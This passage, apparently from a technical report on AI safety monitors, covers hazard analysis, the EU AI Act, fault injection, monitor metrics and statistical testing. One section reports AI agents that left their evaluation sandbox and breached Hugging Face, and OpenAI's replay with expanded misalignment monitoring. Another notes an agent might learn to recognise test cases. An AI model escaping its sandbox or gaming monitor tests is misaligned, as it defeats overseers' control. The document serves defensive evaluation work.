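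Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every evaluation it found all the causes that traditional methods found and many others, at much lower cost. The independent evidence is more mixed.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students, divided into three equal groups, analyzed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

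The students had little experience with the methods, so trained analysts might work faster. The experiment also counted requirements, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Ten variations on "the door must not open while the train is moving" may be less useful than one requirement that nobody else thought of.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards in a system with machine learning. An extended version, which also covers the development process and the inner functions of the learned component, found more but was more complex and took longer. The researchers who made this comparison had designed the extended version, and the handbook's comparison has the same weakness.

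Counting the hazards a method finds doesn't show how many it missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts predicted with the hazards that occurred over a system's lifetime. For AI monitors, researchers could give several teams the design documents of systems that later had accidents, without telling them about the accidents. Each team would use one method, and the researchers would count the real causes it found, the hours it spent and the false leads it produced. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. That is the right kind of test, but they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details.

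Carlucci and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they rejected FMEA on theoretical grounds without trying it on their coding agent. No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of these methods on an AI system and its monitor. The case for using STPA for such systems rests mainly on good reasoning and on examples that STPA's users chose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the systems interact with people or other systems. That wording is broad enough to include coupled failures.

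The article lets developers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't generally require it. It also doesn't require developers to show that a backup fails independently of the main system, or prescribe a method of hazard analysis. A developer could add a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first and still describe the design as redundant.

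The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A hiring system that learned only from the applicants it had selected would create such a loop. The rule doesn't cover the faster loop in which a safety filter and a controller react to each other.

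These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 15 won't directly apply to a self-driving car's emergency braking even after those dates.

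## Testing the system and its monitor together

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of ways a system and its monitor could fail together. Tests show which of those failures happen, and sometimes reveal unlisted ones. But many tests leave out the interaction that causes these failures. Testers who only feed labeled examples to a monitor can count its errors, but can't see what the primary system does after an alarm.

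### Five kinds of test

Suppose a company wants to test a monitor that can stop its database agent from deleting records that have no copy. The table lists five kinds of test, starting with the one that involves the least interaction.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark: the monitor classifies labeled commands | Error rates on known cases | Whether this agent makes such errors, or whether alarms come in time |
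| Replay: the monitor reads recordings of the agent's past runs | Performance on the agent's own errors, in their real order | What the agent would have done after an alarm |
| Paired runs: each task runs twice from the same starting point, with and without the monitor | Damage that the monitor averts or causes | Effects that build up over many tasks |
| Closed-loop test: the agent, monitor, database and staff work together in a copy of the system | Retries, queues, recoveries and repeated interventions | Anything that the copy leaves out |
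| Live trial: the company uses the monitor in its real system | Problems caused by real users, workloads and faults | Very rare hazards, or what would have happened without an intervention |

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that monitors are easier to test than the neural networks they watch, because a monitor gives a single yes-or-no verdict on a better-defined problem. They suggest that to test most monitors for correctness, developers may only need to check that the monitors flag artificially altered data. A company can run such a benchmark after every change to a monitor's code and quickly find out if the monitor has stopped working, but the results are weak evidence of how much harm the monitor prevents.

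A replay uses more realistic cases, but after the first alarm it no longer shows what would have happened with the monitor running. If the monitor would have stopped the agent ten minutes into an hour-long run, the other 50 minutes would not have happened as recorded, so testers should not credit the monitor for alarms in those minutes. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

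Paired runs, with and without the monitor, show what its interventions change. In the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor could brake only just before a recorded crash. If testers let the monitor act at any time, they can also count the accidents it causes. With a language-model agent, they have to repeat each pair because the agent may behave differently by chance. If it wrongly deletes records in 10% of runs, two runs without any monitor will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

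A closed-loop test can run for days and include many agents that share one review queue. Its reliability depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, so engineers often test in several copies, one after another. Jäger and colleagues tested their Simplex design for a mobile robot in a simple mathematical simulation, then in a detailed simulator, and finally on the physical robot.

Live trials often begin in shadow mode, in which the monitor raises alarms but can't intervene. This reveals false alarms on real traffic without disturbing anyone's work, but it can't reveal the harm that interventions would cause. Testers also may not know which alarms are correct. Ferreira and colleagues advise recording the data so that it can be labeled later, and repeating the evaluation periodically because the inputs may change.

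### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does for the whole system. Let S be a score for how safe a run was and M a score for how much useful work the system did. The primary system is f, the monitor is m, and f* is an imaginary primary system that makes no errors. E is the average over all situations. In slightly simplified notation:

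safety gain = E[S(f with m) − S(f)]

residual hazard = E[S(f*) − S(f with m)]

availability cost = E[M(f) − M(f with m)]

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains, so the two add up to the hazard of the primary system without the monitor. If the monitor causes accidents, safety gain falls and may become negative. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

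These measures can rank two monitors in the opposite order from a detection score. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, and its vision system makes an error on 100 of them. Most of the errors are harmless, such as mistaking a tree for a lamppost, but 20 would lead to a collision. Monitor A is good at finding mislabeled objects anywhere in the picture. Monitor B checks mainly for obstacles in the robot's path. Any alarm stops the robot in time but ends the delivery.

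| | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision errors detected | – | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms on trips without errors | – | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Collisions | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Completed deliveries | 980 | 857 | 893 |
| Safety gain | – | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Residual hazard | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Availability cost | – | 0.123 | 0.087 |

Monitor A detects 90% of the errors and monitor B only 60%, with the same false-alarm rate. But the robot has four times as many collisions with monitor A. It also completes fewer deliveries, because many of monitor A's correct alarms stop trips that would have ended safely.

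Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. The test car had to detect and brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, glare, missing pixels and other faults in the camera images. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored the same monitor in two ways.

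| What the score counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting pedestrians | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first score showed the monitor removing three-quarters of the hazard with little downside, but the second showed it preventing only half of the accidents and cutting driving time by 80%. The scores differ partly because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The first score counts a false alarm on one of the 220 frames as a single error, but in the second, an early false alarm eliminates nearly all of the driving time. If false alarms occurred at random on 6.5% of frames, the car would stop after about 15 frames on average.

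The researchers injected the image faults deliberately, assumed that the car could stop instantly, and had only about eight accidents to prevent, so these figures are not estimates for real cars. But both scores come from the same monitor in the same set of runs, so the gap between them shows that a monitor can score well on detection even when the system as a whole performs poorly.

In their test of emergency landings by drones, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored it on rejecting unsafe landing zones, but only about a third when they scored the zone the drone finally chose. If the monitor rejects a good zone and the drone finds no other, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, so a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability.

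What counts as harm depends on the system. If an answer is streamed, the safety score has to include any text the customer saw before the filter stopped the answer. Someone also has to decide how much availability to give up for a given gain in safety, because the formulas don't determine that.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Many monitors for neural networks look for inputs unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Researchers often test such a monitor by mixing ordinary pictures with unusual ones and counting how many of the unusual ones it flags. This test assumes that the network is right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones.

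Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption with a simulated perfect detector. They could do this because they had built the test sets and knew which pictures were unusual. They paired each of three collections of ordinary pictures with nine kinds of unusual ones and used two network designs, which made 54 tests. The unusual pictures showed objects from unknown categories, had changes such as blur, or contained deliberate attacks.

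Even the perfect detector missed errors, because the networks also got some ordinary pictures wrong. With pictures from unknown categories, where it did best, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse with altered and attacked pictures.

The monitor also rejected many correct answers. One network was right on 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of the same pictures after the researchers brightened them. If a monitor rejects all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar, about four out of five rejections discard a correct answer. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that the best one at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not always the best at detecting errors.

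Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend scoring monitors on whether they catch the network's errors. Developers can do this with existing monitors and data by relabeling the test cases. The researchers also suggest training monitors to recognize normal data using only the training pictures that the network gets right. For one type of monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

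Later studies have taken up the recommendation. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which examines how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects the system's wrong predictions and accepts its correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a driving monitor by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

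In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft, and found uses for both. One monitor checked the pictures for unusual brightness, color and detail. Another checked the network's internal values for signs of an error. The table gives every figure as a share of all pictures.

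| Pictures | Network wrong | Unfamiliar-input monitor: errors caught | Unfamiliar-input monitor: correct results rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On the standard pictures, the two monitors caught almost the same share of errors, but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected more than twice as many correct results. On noisy pictures, the error monitor caught very few of the errors. The researchers explain that it relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

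The unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error in heavy noise by rejecting every picture. That may be right if the pilot can take over, but it may be dangerous if the aircraft has no other guidance. Dario and colleagues counted pictures, not landings, so we can't tell from the table whether rejecting every picture is safe. Their measures have the same names as those in the pedestrian test, but here they are detection scores.

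Dario and colleagues also added a third monitor, which checked that the aircraft was within its normal approach path. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors on the standard pictures but rejected correct results on 31% of those pictures. They conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Injecting faults

The tests so far assume that the monitor receives its input and keeps running. Fault injection removes that assumption. For the database agent, the procedure could be:

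1. Define the safe state. For example, within 10 seconds of a fault, the agent has stopped and every record is either unchanged or fully updated.
2. Run a task without any fault, to confirm that it works and to have a record for comparison.
3. Run it again and introduce one fault at a chosen moment.
4. Record whether the system reached the safe state, how long it took, and whether the staff received an accurate message.
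5. Remove the fault and check that the system returns to normal with all its protections on.
6. Repeat with other faults, at other moments and in other operating modes.

| Fault | Example | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The monitor receives each command a minute late | The database holds the command until the monitor has checked it |
| Drop | One command in three never reaches the monitor | The database refuses commands that have no approval |
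| Repeat | The monitor receives an old, harmless command again | Its approval doesn't apply to the new command |
| Corrupt | The text of a command breaks off halfway | The monitor reports that it can't judge the command |
| Crash | The monitor stops running | The agent loses its access to the database |
| Mode change during an intervention | The fallback model takes over just after the monitor stops the agent | The stop also applies to the fallback model |

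Engineers have to check the final state of the system as well as whether the monitor raised an alarm. If the monitor correctly reports a corrupted command but the agent deletes the records anyway, the system has failed the test.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. A crash before the monitor approves a command may only cause a delay, but a crash just after it approves the first half of a change may leave the database partly updated. Engineers therefore need to inject the same fault at many points, especially between a check and the action that depends on it.

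Jäger and colleagues report that their robot's Simplex design stayed safe when they injected faults. The decision module took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands. To show the same for another machine, engineers would have to inject the faults it is likely to encounter.

### Searching for likely failures

Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to test one by one. If each of six faults can occur at any of ten moments, there are 60 single faults to test, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. Most tests in a random sample would use combinations that do no harm.

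Search-based testing uses a program to choose which combinations of conditions to test. The program runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to failure, and uses the result to choose what to try next. If a one-second delay in the monitor's input leaves the robot 3 meters from a wall and a two-second delay leaves it 1 meter away, the program will try longer delays or add a wet floor.

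The search should also favor events that are likely to happen. For a sequence of events e₁ to e_T, the program can look for the one that maximizes

log p(e₁) + log p(e₂) + … + log p(e_T)

among all sequences that end in failure. Here p is the probability of each event, given what has happened before. Suppose one failure needs a rare sensor fault with a probability of one in a million. Another needs three ordinary and unrelated events, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The second failure has a probability of 1 in 125,000, so it is eight times as likely and more urgent to fix.

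Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, which watches for nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. Their program used reinforcement learning to choose disturbances in a simulator, and it found likely sequences of events that ended in near midair collisions. The program didn't need access to the system's inner workings, so testers can use the same method on a neural network.

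A search can find failures, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in normal use, because the program deliberately looks for conditions that cause them. Finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, since the search may have been too short or the simulator may lack an event that would cause one. The program may also exploit a fault in the simulator, so engineers have to check that each failure it finds could really happen.

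### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In October 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July, with its expanded monitoring system running. According to Business Today, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

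The replay is a useful minimum test, because a new monitoring system that missed the incident it was meant to prevent would be seriously faulty. But it is weak evidence about how the system would handle future incidents, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this attack and its engineers already knew what the agents had done. A fair test would use incidents the engineers had never studied. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and no outside group has published a check of the result.

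The replay also assumes that the monitoring is on. In July, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior were not running on the evaluations where the attack began, so a better detector would not have closed that gap. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and left out some other work with tools.

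A recording also doesn't show what people would have done with the alert. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's belief that its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services". That is plausible with 30 hours to spare. But OpenAI's report on the incident says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so a signal in July didn't guarantee quick action. The breach that the system flagged in September is better evidence of how people respond to alerts, because the monitors were running and a person responded.

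A stronger replay would include many incidents and many harmless runs. Outsiders could choose them after the company had finalized the monitor's settings, and the company could then report false alarms as well as detections. Even then, the company would need closed-loop tests to find out what the agents do when someone interrupts them.

### Checking the monitor in live use

A monitor can stop working after it has passed every test, so a company has to keep checking it. For example, the company can send it harmless test cases with known answers, such as the fake deletion request in a heartbeat signal. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to check that screeners notice them.

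For the database agent, the fake request could name customer records that exist only in a dummy database. The test command has to take the same route as a real one, or the test may miss a fault along the way. The command also has to be harmless even if the monitor fails to block it. The test program should also send commands that the monitor ought to approve, to check for false alarms.

Suppose the company sends one dangerous test case every ten minutes, or 144 a day. It will notice a complete failure within about ten minutes, but a partial failure takes longer. If the share of test cases caught falls from 95% to 80%, expected misses rise from about 7 a day to about 29, which should be obvious within a day.

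Reviewing 144 test alerts a day at five minutes each would take 12 hours, so most tests can end just before the alert reaches a person. The company should still let a few alerts reach a person, because only those tests can show whether someone opens the alert and stops the agent in time. It should tell staff soon afterward that the case was a test, so that nobody keeps investigating it.

Test cases can become too easy. If they always use the same dummy database, a monitor that keeps learning may come to recognize the database's name, and so may an agent that takes part in the tests. Developers need to vary the cases, add new ones based on real failures, and keep test cases out of the monitor's training data.

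Known test cases can't reveal a kind of hazard that nobody has thought of, so a company still has to review a random sample of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's system begins with activation probes. The company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next stage of review. The sample has a 5% chance of including any one event the probes miss, and about a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 separate missed events.

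### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor averts the harm in every one of n hazardous test cases. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is r and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a monitor's true miss rate is r, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent test cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n for large n. Testers who see no misses in n cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n, so 300 cases without a miss support a claim of at most 1%.

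| Hazardous cases | Highest plausible miss rate with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 15% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1.6% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 0.16% |

Testers who find one miss need about 470 cases in total to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%. If they repair the monitor, they can't delete the miss and add new cases to the old count, because the earlier cases tested a different monitor.

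Only hazardous cases count toward n. If an agent creates a hazard in one task out of 10,000, testers need about 3 million ordinary tasks to observe 300 hazards. Setting up hazardous situations deliberately is faster, but the bound then applies to the mix of hazards the testers chose. If only 10 of the 300 cases involve a certain kind of hazard, the monitor could still miss up to about 26% of that kind, even if it caught all 10.

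The cases also have to be independent. Dario and colleagues had 2,212 standard test pictures, but these showed only 79 runways. When the researchers divided their training data, they kept all pictures of a runway together because they are so similar. If a monitor made no mistakes on a set like this, the bound would be 0.14% if every picture counted as an independent case, but 3.7% if every runway counted as one case. The second figure is safer if the monitor tends to fail on all pictures of the same runway.

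As with coverage, an alarm that fails to prevent the harm counts as a miss. If the monitor raises an alarm in all 300 cases but the agent still finishes the deletion in 12, the company counts 12 misses.

### Retesting after a change

When developers change the primary system, they have to restart the count from zero, because the 300 cases were failures of the old version. Guerin and colleagues likewise state that their measures apply only to a specific primary system in a specific setting.

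Retesting takes less work when only the monitor changes, because the primary system's hazards should be much the same as before and testers can start by running the new monitor on the saved cases. But if developers used those cases to improve the monitor, the cases no longer support the 3/n bound, because the monitor may have learned those specific cases. A company therefore needs some hazardous cases that its monitor developers never see.

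Few companies will run hundreds of new hazardous cases after every small update. Cheaper regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, can reject a bad version early:

- Rerun the saved hazardous scenarios with the new primary system and the monitor together. If the old pair averted all 300 and the new pair misses four, the developers have found a problem. If it misses none, they still know little about new kinds of failure.
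- Give the old and new systems the same tasks and study the cases where their results differ. Lee and colleagues extended their search program to look for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which suits this purpose.
- Collect a few dozen of the new system's failures without the monitor and sort them by type. A type that was rare or absent before needs its own tests.
- Run the monitor on outputs from both versions and compare its scores. A large shift suggests that the old alarm threshold no longer fits.
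- Repeat the fault injection tests, including a crash and a mode change. An update may have altered the connections between components as well as the model.

Companies that train models can add a scan for graders that read the model's reasoning, like the one OpenAI built.

A company can run a smaller number of these tests on every version and the full number only on the version it plans to release. It can also release that version in stages. After 60 new hazardous cases without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%, which may be low enough for an agent that works on a copy of the database. If the company requires a bound of 1% before the agent may delete real records, it needs another 240 cases without a miss on the same version.
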